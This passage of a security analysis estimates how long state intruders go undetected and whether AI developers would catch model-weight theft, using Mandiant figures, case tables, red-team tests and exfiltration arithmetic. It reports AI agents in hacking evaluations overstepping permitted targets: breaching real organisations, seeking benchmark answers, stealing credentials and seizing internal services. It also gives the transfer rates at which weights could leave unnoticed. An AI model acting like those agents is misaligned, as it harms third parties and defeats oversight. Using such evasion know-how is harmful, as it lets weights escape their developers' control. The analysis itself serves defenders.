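The spread also determines how far chance could have moved the median. With 46 cases, the median's 95% confidence interval runs from the 16th shortest stay to the 31st. If nearly all the spies stayed for about four months, that interval would be narrow. If almost half stayed under a week and most of the rest over a year, it would run from less than a week to more than a year.

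The way Mandiant classifies cases may push the median up. It counts an intrusion as espionage when it judges that spying was the motive, but an intruder whom defenders remove in the first few days has often done too little to reveal a motive. Mandiant saw no attempt to make money in 70% of its 2025 investigations, and some of those probably involved spies it couldn't identify. If so, the median leaves out some of the intrusions that were caught fastest. Missing logs push the median down by making long intrusions look shorter.

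### North Korean IT workers

North Korean IT workers hired under false names also had a median dwell time of 122 days. The match is probably a coincidence. This median must also come from few cases, because insiders of all kinds accounted for 6% of the investigations in which Mandiant could establish how the intruder got in, or at most about 25 cases. Most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers.

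Employers interview these workers, hire them and give them accounts, so there is no unauthorised login to trigger an alert. Their dwell time is essentially how long they kept the job before somebody found out who they were, which in several cases took more than a year.

Better intrusion detection would do little to shorten these stays. An employer is more likely to catch a false identity by checking that the person on video calls matches the documents, or that the company laptop is where the employee claims to live. The workers are mainly there for the salary, so a long stay needn't involve a large theft.

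Their success is still a warning for AI developers, because a government that can get people hired to earn salaries could also get someone hired to steal model weights. Mandiant has also seen criminals bribe contractors for access. The main protection against both is to limit what any one employee can copy, which is a different problem from detecting an outside intruder.

### The BRICKSTORM cases

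BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, which is malware that lets an intruder return to a machine and control it. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes Mandiant's investigations of it at American law firms, technology companies and online software providers from March 2025 onwards. In several cases, the intruders logged in to the victim's internal code stores and downloaded archives of code, and a leading AI developer is the same kind of target.

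The 393-day figure is a mean, unlike the 122-day figure, so one or two very long intrusions could account for much of it. Mandiant found BRICKSTORM in 1.2% of its 2025 investigations, or about five of an estimated 412. If the average covers five cases, their dwell times total 1,965 days. If one of those intrusions lasted four years, the other four would average 126 days.

Yoder and colleagues' account suggests that more than one stay was long, though they don't give the number of cases or the longest stay. In many investigations, the victim's logs didn't go back far enough to show how the intruder had got in. Mandiant points out that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and that even 360 days would be too short for the average BRICKSTORM case. Because the early logs were missing, the real average could be above 393 days.

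Mandiant repeated the 393-day figure in its 2026 report but did not say whether it had added any cases since September 2025. More cases probably came to light. When the research appeared, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told The Stack that he expected many organisations that searched their networks to find the group had been there for some time.

### Ten documented intrusions

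Accounts of individual cases give details that averages can't. The software company SolarWinds published a timeline of the intrusion into its systems. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, examined the theft of emails by the Chinese group Storm-0558. Microsoft described how the Russian group Midnight Blizzard got into its corporate email. The security company Dragos investigated a break-in by the Chinese group Volt Typhoon at a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Cisco investigated break-ins at telecoms companies by another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon.

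F5, a network equipment maker, disclosed when it learned of the intrusion but not when the intruder got in, so the entry date below comes from Bloomberg's reporting. Ribbon Communications, a telecoms supplier, gave both dates in a filing to the US financial regulator, and Vicens reported on the filing for Reuters.

The last three cases became public in 2026. The security company Volexity investigated an intrusion by a Chinese group it calls VerdantBamboo. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the intrusion began at least 18 months before it was discovered. Another company, Sygnia, reconstructed an intrusion by the China-linked group Velvet Ant. SecurityBrief UK quotes Sygnia's lead investigator, who wrote that the earliest traces dated from 2016. In the third case, the Russian group APT28 used an infected Word document to enter the network of a naval shipbuilder in a NATO country and went unnoticed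 for two months, according to InternetUA's *Російські хакери два місяці залишалися непоміченими в мережі оборонного підприємства НАТО* (2026).

| Case | Entry | Detection | Time between | Who noticed | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (Russia) | September 2019 | December 2020 | 15 months | FireEye, a customer | Second phone registered to an employee's account |
| Storm-0558, Microsoft's email service (China) | May 2023 | June 2023 | 1 month | US State Department, a customer | Alert about access to mailboxes |
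| Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft (Russia) | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | About 7 weeks | Microsoft | Activity in email logs |
| Volt Typhoon, Littleton utility (China) | February 2023 | November 2023 | About 10 months | FBI | Not disclosed |
| Salt Typhoon, a telecoms company (China) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More than 3 years | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| F5 (China suspected) | Late 2023 | August 2025 | About 20 months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
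| Ribbon (state not named) | December 2024 | September 2025 | 9 months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| VerdantBamboo, victim not named (China) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | At least 18 months | Not disclosed | Unusual traffic from a storage appliance |
| Velvet Ant, victim not named (China) | 2016 or earlier | Not disclosed | Nearly 10 years | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| APT28, naval shipbuilder (Russia) | July 2026 | September 2026 or later | At least 2 months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

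These ten cases are famous mostly because they were large, embarrassing or unusually long. Intrusions that defenders catch within a day or two rarely make the news, and nobody can report one that is still undiscovered. The average dwell time of the ten is therefore meaningless as an estimate of how long state intruders usually stay.

The 15 months for SolarWinds start when the intruders entered that company. They then hid malicious code in an update to its network management software. Customers could download the update from March 2020, so the intruders could have been inside a customer's network for up to nine months. Daily Security Review's *Ribbon Communications Breach Linked to Foreign State Hackers, Exposing Telecom Supply Chains* describes the Ribbon intruders as undetected for nearly a year, but the dates it gives are nine months apart.

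In the Storm-0558 case, the one month covers only the reading of emails. The group got into the mailboxes with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Neither Microsoft nor the review board could establish when or how the group had stolen the key, and defenders noticed only its later use. If a thief runs stolen model weights on their own computers, the developer might not be able to detect even that use.

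Several of the most recent state intrusions are missing from the table because nobody has published an entry date. In November 2026, the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies discovered a breach that exposed unclassified information, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Officials also found intrusions at the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that officials believe the attackers used an AI hacking framework called ARTEX. Hackers tied to China are most likely responsible, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). Without entry dates, we can't tell from these cases whether AI makes spies easier or harder to detect.

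Reporting on an espionage campaign that Palo Alto Networks disclosed in February 2026 has a similar gap. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the intruders read government emails and communications about military and police operations, and stayed in some systems for months. This doesn't show how quickly the other victims found them.

### How do defenders find state intruders?

In two of the ten cases, a customer noticed the intrusion before the supplier did. In late 2020 FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, saw that one of its employees seemed to have registered a second phone for logging in. Staff asked the employee, who knew nothing about it, and traced the intruder to the SolarWinds update, which thousands of other organisations had also installed.

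The State Department detected Storm-0558 about a month after the group began reading emails, using an alert that the department's own staff had written. Microsoft, which ran the email service, had not noticed the intrusion. The alert depended on a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft included only in its more expensive plans at the time. Customers without the log had little chance of detecting the intrusion.

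Other victims learn of an intrusion from a government. Littleton's manager found out when the FBI called. Salt Typhoon came to light partly because the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had seen the group on federal networks before identifying it. Jen Easterly, who then led the agency, said the sighting helped investigators get access to servers the group was renting, which exposed more of the campaign.

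Watching the attackers' own equipment can reveal many victims at once. In 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted two hacking platforms run by QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and named NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate among the group's victims. A researcher at the internet carrier Lumen told The Hacker News that he had tracked the operation for more than 18 months and that it had been active since May 2018. Some victims may have found and removed the intruders themselves during that time, so these dates don't show how long each intrusion went unnoticed.

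A search prompted by someone else's disclosure can be just as productive. After FireEye's disclosure, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the SolarWinds intruders had gone on to compromise. Mandiant released a free scanner for BRICKSTORM, and several of its customers found the malware by scanning their backups, in some cases after the intruders had deleted it from the live systems. Searches like these tend to find long stays, which may be one reason the BRICKSTORM average is so high.

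Finding intruders also depends on luck and on someone's willingness to investigate a small oddity. The VerdantBamboo investigation began with a storage appliance that was connecting to an unfamiliar address when it should have contacted only its maker's cloud service, according to VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*. Appliances have few legitimate reasons to contact the internet, so a company that checks their connections has a good chance of noticing an unusual one, but many companies don't check.

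Noticing unusual activity doesn't always expose an intruder. Wired reported that the Justice Department saw strange traffic from a server running SolarWinds software in May 2020, more than six months before FireEye's discovery. The department brought in Mandiant, and SolarWinds also investigated, but none of them found the cause. If they had, customers who downloaded the update in March could have learned of the intruders after two or three months instead of nine.

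In 34% of all Mandiant's 2025 cases, another organisation warned the victim. Mandiant doesn't publish a separate figure for espionage, but the share may well be higher, because spies don't send ransom notes and work hard to avoid setting off alerts. The espionage figure would help an AI developer judge how far it could rely on its own monitoring.

### Why do state intruders last longer?

State intruders probably stay hidden so long mainly because of where they hide. EDR usually can't run on edge devices or on hypervisors, the software that hosts virtual machines. Companies often leave this equipment off their inventories and rarely restart it, and it has little room to store logs. Mandiant has seen spies carry out a growing share of each operation from such devices. Salt Typhoon, for example, collected passwords and sensitive data as they passed through network equipment, so it had less need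 to touch the computers that defenders monitor most closely.

The initial break-in can also be hard to detect. Mandiant's parent company estimates that in 2025, attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities an average of seven days before vendors released fixes. So a company that installs every update on the day it is released can still have an intruder on its firewall.

After getting in, spies try to obtain valid credentials. From then on, most of what they do looks like an administrator's ordinary work, so analysts have to notice that a legitimate account is being misused. Some spies also avoid the victim's defences by entering through a supplier. UNC1549, a suspected Iranian group that targets aerospace and defence companies, has often broken into less protected service providers and used their existing connections to reach its intended targets.

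State intruders also use little malware that security software would recognise. They prefer the tools already on the victim's systems, and any malware they do bring may differ for each victim. Yoder and colleagues found no malware samples or control addresses that two BRICKSTORM victims had in common, so a list of technical clues from one victim was of little use to the next. Mandiant advises companies to look for unusual behaviour instead.

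Erased or expired logs make an intrusion hard to recognise even when somebody is looking. One suspected state group went undetected for several years after deleting login records, falsifying the dates on files and keeping its malware only in memory. Companies also help intruders by not keeping detailed records for long enough. EDR alerts often last 180 days or more, but the detailed records behind them typically last 7 to 30 days, so an analyst who returns to an alert after three months may be unable to see what happened around it.

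Mandiant's 2026 report describes four espionage campaigns: two by Chinese groups, one by UNC1549, and one by the unnamed group that erased its traces. All four groups posed as legitimate users, prioritized long-term access, and stayed in some networks for several years.

The BRICKSTORM intruders were most interested in the emails of particular people, and they also took passwords and code. Stealing these requires moving little data compared with a large model's weights. The long stays are therefore strong evidence that a spy can hide their presence, but weaker evidence that a spy could hide a very large transfer.

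### Spies who stay after detection

Detecting state intruders often doesn't get rid of them. VerdantBamboo returned to its victim after the first clean-up, using stolen administrator credentials to get in through the firewall. Investigators later found that the group had also compromised the company that managed the victim's IT and had probably first reached the victim from there, so removing it from the victim's network alone left it with a way back.

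Velvet Ant had altered the victim's login system. The Hacker News (2026) explains that resetting passwords achieves little when an attacker controls the system that checks them. The group had also reached a part of the network with no direct internet connection by passing commands through a web server. When defenders find one of its hiding places, the group moves to equipment they watch less closely.

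Some spies monitor their victims' investigations. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders installed a new copy of the backdoor after the victim had begun its incident response, and set it to stay silent until a date months later. A few quiet weeks would therefore not have shown that the network was clean.

Midnight Blizzard also continued its attack after Microsoft detected it in January 2024. In March, Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to seek further access, and had reached some of the company's source code repositories. The seven-week dwell time therefore understates how long Microsoft was exposed. Detecting an intruder before the weights are stolen helps an AI developer only if it then removes the intruder completely, or at least cuts off every route to the weights.

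### State intruders caught within days

Defenders sometimes catch intruders much faster. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported an intruder it believed was probably working for a state. The intruder got in on 14 November 2023 with credentials stolen in an earlier breach at another company. Cloudflare detected the intruder on 23 November and had cut off their access by the next day.

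Nine days is a short dwell time for a state intruder, but it may have been long enough to steal code. The intruder viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server they controlled inside Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left the network, so it treated them as stolen.

In 2024, during the Salt Typhoon campaign, T-Mobile noticed intruders trying to enter from another telecoms company's network and cut the connection. It reported that the intruders had reached no sensitive customer data, although it couldn't be certain that they belonged to Salt Typhoon.

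In Mandiant's 2025 cases, suspected Chinese spies were among the attackers who exploited flaws in two widely used business products, SAP NetWeaver and Microsoft SharePoint. In the SAP cases and most of the SharePoint cases, investigators saw the attackers establish a foothold and explore, but go no further. Both flaws quickly became public and received a lot of attention, so many organisations knew where to look and may have caught the attackers early. But the spies may also have been waiting, or their next steps may have left no trace.

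A long dwell time doesn't always mean the intruder was active throughout. At the naval shipbuilder, the first signs of APT28 date from 24 July 2026. Three days later, the group had a hidden connection into the internal network, and its last known direct commands came on 31 July. The malware was still active in late August and again on 24 September, possibly because it was running automatically. The dwell time was at least two months, but the group's known direct activity lasted a week. Detection after a month would have seemed fast, but it would have come about three weeks too late to interrupt that activity.

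### Are the longest stays becoming rarer?

Intrusions of more than a year make up a much smaller share of Mandiant's cases than they used to.

| Year | Share lasting more than a year | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19.0% | – |
| 2019 | 20.8% | 45 of 216 |
| 2020 | 14.2% | – |
| 2021 | 8.1% | – |
| 2022 | 11.0% | – |
| 2023 | 6.2% | – |
| 2024 | 7.5% | 32 of 426 |
| 2025 | 6.0% | 25 of 412 |

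The additional short cases in Mandiant's data account for part of this, but the estimated number of cases longer than a year also fell, from 45 in 2019 to 25 in 2025. None of the ransomware cases in 2025 lasted that long, so the fall isn't a result of ransomware gangs announcing themselves sooner. The fall suggests that defenders have become better at finding at least some patient intruders.

However, missing logs could explain part of the fall. If investigators find traces from only the last few months of a two-year intrusion, they record it as lasting one to six months. The estimated number of cases in that range rose from 63 in 2019 to 110 in 2025. Mandiant could test this explanation by publishing how many of those 110 cases were espionage, and in how many the oldest trace coincided with the oldest surviving log.

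## How often do defenders notice an intrusion whose start is known?

A testing team that breaks into a network with permission knows when it got in and how often nobody noticed, whereas incident responders usually know neither. Few organisations publish the results of such tests, and the published results are discouraging. A US federal agency failed to notice a simulated state intruder for about five months. In 2026, AI models undergoing hacking tests broke into real organisations by mistake, and at least two of the victims noticed nothing until the developer told them. Another victim, Hugging Face, reacted within two and a half days, but by then the intruder had copied some of its private source code.

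### A five-month test that a federal agency missed

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to test its defences. In early 2023, the red team of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, began imitating a state intruder at a large federal agency. CISA may test federal agencies without warning, so the agency's security team didn't know about the test, although a few contacts elsewhere in the agency did. The red team took control of two separate parts of the network and went on to reach another organisation's systems. After five months the security team still didn't seem to be investigating, and CISA told it what had happened.

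Parts of the agency had noticed signs of the intrusion. Its EDR software had quarantined several of the red team's tools, but staff didn't always review EDR alerts daily. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd network activity, and the security team never heard about it. When a bug in one of the red team's tools sent out 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, the agency's monitoring didn't flag it as unusual. The time to the first alert may therefore have been short, even though the time to a proper response was at least five months.

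If a real spy had broken in and the agency had learned of it from a CISA warning, an incident response firm would have recorded a dwell time of up to five months, not far above Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage. It might well have recorded less, because the agency kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days and its analysts misjudged when the breach began by trusting file dates that the red team had changed. Five months is also the minimum time the intrusion would have gone unnoticed, since it came to light only because CISA ended the exercise.

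CISA made the test easier than a real attack by doing three things a state intruder would not. It left the logs intact. It told its contacts about the vulnerable server soon after breaking in. Once it had reached its first objectives, it also deliberately imitated clumsier attackers to get the defenders' attention. Even after the warning about the server, the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix and never examined the affected servers thoroughly. The case can't show how often federal agencies miss intruders, since it covers only one agency and CISA probably published it because so much went wrong.

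### MITRE's tests of monitoring services

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, has tested companies that sell managed detection and response. In the round announced in June 2024 (MITRE, 2024), 11 providers faced imitations of menuPass, a group based in China, and of an affiliate of the ransomware gang ALPHV BlackCat. The test lasted five days, according to Palo Alto Networks, which took part. The providers didn't know in advance which groups they would face, and they weren't allowed to block anything. Bitdefender, a security company, says that there were 43 attack steps and that the providers used their own tools.

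MITRE knows every step that its team took, so it can count the ones a provider missed. The share of steps detected is different from the share of intrusions detected. A provider that had only a 10% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, would have a 99% chance of noticing at least one of the 43. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a provider that can't see a particular machine will miss everything that happens on it. A provider could also detect nearly every step and miss the theft.

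After MITRE's 2022 round, VentureBeat named CrowdStrike, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks the four best providers because they had detected more of the 76 techniques than the others. That is a reasonable measure of how much a provider can see, but not of whether it would notice an unexpected attack, because the providers knew that one was coming that week. The federal agency's problem was that nobody was looking at the alerts.

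### Organisations that Claude entered by mistake

Some of the most useful evidence from 2026 comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

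The earliest of these intrusions dates from April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed. If one of those two was breached in April, it had missed the intrusion for at least 88 days. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, and started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

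Anthropic found these victims in the attacker's records, so the sample includes victims that detected nothing. They also hadn't volunteered for a test and had no reason to expect one. But two misses out of two are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 16% to 100%. The models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so these organisations were probably easier targets than a leading AI developer.

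In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, which would be an excellent detection time in any of the incident response reports, but 15 systems had already run the package. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude stole credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

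### How long did Hugging Face take?

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. They were looking for the test's answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 13 July.

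noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the length of this activity at four and a half days. Hugging Face's dwell time was shorter, because the agents spent the first two days mostly on other organisations' systems. The technical report by OpenAI gives the time of each step, so we can start the clock when the agents first got secrets out of a Hugging Face production server.

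| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first access |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Agents read secrets from a production server | 0 |
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a server | 11 hours |
| Sunday 12 July, 17:28 | 731 MB of private test data reaches OpenAI's systems | 37 hours |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code | 44 hours |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | 58 hours |

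Hugging Face cut the agents' network access before their last action, so it must have detected them in less than 58 hours. Counting from 10 July, when the agents confirmed that some leaked user credentials worked, would add 19 hours. Either way, detection was far quicker than in the espionage cases in Mandiant's data. But Hugging Face cut the access about 13 hours too late to protect its source code.

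Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. According to noze, several of the company's tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their severity. Two thirds of the recorded actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that staff did not act on some of the signals until Monday.

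### How long did OpenAI take?

OpenAI was slower to recognise what the same models were doing inside its own network. The models started as authorised users of a research system, then took over Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages to that system.

| | First compromise | Second compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 26 June, 20:15: agents become administrators | 8 July, 00:06: agents regain internet access |
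| First alert | 27 June | 19 July, 12:03 |
| Response | 5 July, 19:50: staff open a security incident | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin stopping the test runs |
| Start to alert | 28 hours at most | 11.5 days |
| Start to response | 9 days | 11.7 days |

Responders investigated the first alert, traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. They took it seriously only after the agents had created so much traffic that Artifactory crashed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that in late May another internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the July response didn't know about the message board the agents were using. The same thing happened at the federal agency, where some staff had seen part of the problem that the people responsible for dealing with it had not.

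Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The agents were back within about two days. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own models were probably the intruders.

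The response to the second alert took more than five hours. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud store where OpenAI kept them, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

OpenAI's staff might have reacted faster to an outsider, because odd behaviour is normal in a hacking test. But a state intruder would try not to crash anything, and without the crash, the first compromise could have lasted more than nine days.

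Organisations that test models don't always notice immediately when a model breaks the rules. The UK AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted targets in a test that began on 25 July. Two of the events involved an OpenAI model. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, so it took at most nine days to notice them.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, got into Anthropic's business systems under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Cathedral's AI agents entered through third-party software. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage, adds that Cathedral reached meeting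 notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic says the intrusion didn't reach model weights or the code of its AI systems.

The 12 hours is the time the agents needed to find a way in, not a dwell time or a breakout time. It excludes several days in which, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had tried and failed to break into Anthropic's own software.

Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. That would be a good result, and much better than the federal agency's. But "some" doesn't show how much Anthropic missed, and the published accounts don't give the time of the first access, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. The two companies also disagree about what happened. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and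 of not disclosing everything it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the minimum. In a well-designed test, an independent referee would hold the intruder's logs, which would leave much less room for dispute.

### Do tests make defenders look better than they are?

Most of the differences between a test and a real state intrusion favour the defenders being tested. Organisations that ask for a test probably care more about security than those that don't. The critical infrastructure organisation in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, for example, asked to be assessed. Companies also have more reason to publish a good result than a bad one.

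Staff at the federal agency were accustomed to catching its internal red teams, which relied on particular methods. CISA used unfamiliar methods and got past nearly all of their detection rules. An AI developer that catches its own red team nine times out of ten may therefore do much worse against a new opponent.

Test teams also have less time than state intruders. CISA's team had five months, while some state groups have stayed in a network for years. A patient intruder can wait for a good opportunity where a test team with a deadline has to take risks, although each extra month is also another chance to make a mistake.

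Some rules have the opposite effect. A red team has to avoid damaging the systems it attacks, and it may have to leave certain machines or employees alone. In MITRE's test, the ban on blocking let the attack continue through steps that a provider would normally have interrupted. Test results are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the rules.

### How to report a test without hiding the misses

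Suppose an AI developer hires outside teams to stage ten intrusions, each lasting up to 90 days. Its defenders detect five, on days 1, 3, 8, 20 and 45. One intrusion ends undetected on day 30 because the developer replaces the systems involved. The other four are still undetected on day 90.

The median time to detection was eight days for the five intrusions that were caught. A developer that published only this number would make its defences look far better than they are, because it leaves out the undetected intrusions. Incident response data has the same bias, but here the developer knows how many intrusions it missed.

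The usual way to account for trials that end before defenders detect the intrusion is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each day with a detection, we multiply the share of intrusions still undetected by the fraction of running trials in which defenders detected nothing that day.

| Day | Trials running undetected | Detected that day | Estimated share still undetected |
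|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 45 | 5 | 1 | 60% × 4/5 = 48% |
| 90 | 4 | 0 | 48% |

The trial that ended on day 30 counts only until then. The share of intrusions still undetected first falls below half on day 45, so the median time to detection is 45 days instead of eight. The developer can't calculate a mean, because nobody knows how long the four missed intrusions would have lasted.

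This method assumes that whether a trial ends early is unrelated to how hard the intruder was to detect. That assumption fails if a trial ends because the team has reached the model weights, so the developer should count such a trial as a miss. Otherwise the calculation would treat the most successful intruders as if they had run out of time.

A useful report on these trials would include the facts that defenders detected five out of ten, that one ended early and that the estimated median was 45 days. It would give separate times for the first alert, when somebody recognised an intrusion, and containment, since these were days apart in OpenAI's first compromise. It would also include who knew about the test and whether the defenders had faced the same team before.

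Ten trials leave much uncertainty. Five detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate between 19% and 81%, and ten out of ten would show only that the rate is probably above 69%. To be 95% confident of catching more than 95% of such intrusions, a developer would need 59 detections in a row. A developer is unlikely to run 59 tests of several months each, but it could run many shorter ones in which the team starts from a machine inside the network, and use the long tests to find out whether anyone notices the initial break-in.

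## Would a state intruder be noticed before model weights left the network?

If a state intruder could read the weights, an AI developer with the defences of an ordinary company probably wouldn't notice the intruder before the weights were stolen. Sending a terabyte takes about two hours on a fast connection, and Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage is 122 days. But a developer can cap how much data leaves the systems that hold its weights, which could stretch the copying from hours to years. Few other companies use such caps, so their dwell times are a poor guide for a developer that has one.

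### Detection has to come before the last byte

Defenders prevent the theft if they detect the intruder and block the transfer before the last byte the thief needs leaves the network. Let X be the time from initial access until that byte leaves, and B the time from initial access to a successful block. The chance that the developer keeps its weights is the probability that B is shorter than X.

Dwell time covers only part of the time a developer needs to stop an intruder, because it ends at detection and leaves out the time defenders take to cut the intruder off. It also doesn't measure how long the intruder needs to copy the weights. A developer that takes 122 days to stop an intruder still keeps its weights if copying them would have taken 150 days, while a developer that takes one day loses them if copying takes two hours.

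Breakout time covers only an early part of the time an intruder needs to steal model weights, because the intruder still has to find the weights, gain permission to read them and send them out. Time to exfiltration is a closer measure, but the published figures come mostly from thefts of much smaller files.

The thief may also have what they need well before the whole file would have left the network, since a compressed or incomplete copy can still be useful.

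### How long does a terabyte take?

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage each one requires. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) put some leading models at 1 TB or more and expected them to grow.

| Speed of the transfer | Time to send 1 TB |
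|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

The time needed to transfer the weights out grows in proportion to their size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. Its weights total 3.6 TB and would take 33 days to transfer at 10 Mbit/s.

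An intruder who spent all of a 122-day stay on the transfer would need only 0.76 Mbit/s, or about 8 GB a day. CISA's red team accidentally sent out that much in one afternoon, and the federal agency's monitoring didn't flag it. A real intruder would have less time, because they would first have to find the weights. If that took 100 of the 122 days, the transfer would need about 4.2 Mbit/s, still slower than many home internet connections.

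### A simple model of detection

Suppose defenders have the same chance of detecting an intruder each day, whatever the intruder does. If the median time to detection is m days, half of intruders are still undetected after m days and a quarter after 2m. The share still undetected after t days is 2^(−t/m), so the chance of detection during a transfer of t days is 1 − 2^(−t/m).

If a transfer takes 9.3 days and the median dwell time is 122 days, as in espionage cases, the chance of detecting the intruder before the transfer ends is 1 − 2^(−9.3/122), or about 5%. With a median of two days, like that of Sophos' MDR customers, the chance is 96%.

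| Time to send 1 TB | Median of 2 days | Median of 14 days | Median of 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 3% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 22 hours | 27% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 9.3 days | 96% | 37% | 5% |
| 93 days | Almost 100% | 99% | 41% |

These percentages are the chances of detection during the transfer alone. If the intruder first spends 30 days looking for the weights, defenders who take a median of 122 days to detect an intruder have a 20% chance of doing so before a 9.3-day transfer ends. Most of that chance comes from the 30-day search.

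The table also holds only if defenders block the transfer as soon as they detect it. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than five hours to respond to the second alert about its own agents. At 1 Gbit/s, an intruder would finish copying the terabyte before a response that slow, even if the alert came with the first byte.

Brown and colleagues use the same kind of model and assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, because they expect a thief to adjust their activity to stay hidden. That implies a median detection time of 693 days, nearly six times Mandiant's figure for espionage. Slowing a theft down achieves little when detection is this poor. A thief who needs three days succeeds 99.7% of the time, and one who needs 100 days still succeeds 90% of the time. If the median were 14 days, slowing the theft from three days to 100 would cut the thief's chance of success from 86% to under 1%.

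### Where the model breaks down

If every intruder had the same daily chance of being detected, a median dwell time of 14 days would mean that 0.01% of intrusions last more than six months. In Mandiant's data for 2025, 11.6% did, about a thousand times as many, so the daily chance must differ between intruders.

A mixture of two groups comes much closer. Suppose 62% of intruders are careless, with a median of seven days to detection, and 38% are patient, with a median of 100 days. The overall median would then be 14 days, and about 11% of intrusions would last more than six months. These groups are invented, but they illustrate how a single median can hide large differences in the chance of detection. Over a 9.3-day transfer, defenders would have a 60% chance of catching a careless intruder and a 6% chance of catching a patient one.

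Under the mixture, the chance of detection also depends on when the transfer starts. Defenders have a 40% chance of detecting a transfer that begins on the first day. If the intruder has already gone undetected for a month, the chance falls to 11%, because nine in ten of the intruders who remain are patient and therefore harder to detect. The simple model gives 37% in both cases.

The 5% figure for espionage has the same weakness. If there is a similar split behind the 122-day median, between spies caught early and spies who stay for years, then 5% is far too low for a theft in the first days and too high for one that starts later.

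Another problem is that the published medians come mainly from intruders who sent much less than a terabyte, and sending that much data can itself get an intruder noticed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect. Suppose that sending twice as much data per day doubles the daily chance of detection. A thief who doubles the speed is then exposed for half as long, so the overall chance of detection depends only on how much data leaves. Real monitoring won't follow this rule exactly, but if it comes close, the size of the weights protects the developer even from a fast thief.

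### The case that theft comes first

State intruders have stayed for months in companies that take security seriously, such as F5. The median dwell time also understates the problem because it excludes spies who were never found. A thief with four months can copy the weights out slowly, and organisations have missed faster data flows than that would require. Defenders also tend to react late. In Sophos' cases, detection typically came about two hours after the data had left. On this view, a developer should assume that a state intruder who can read the weights will steal them.

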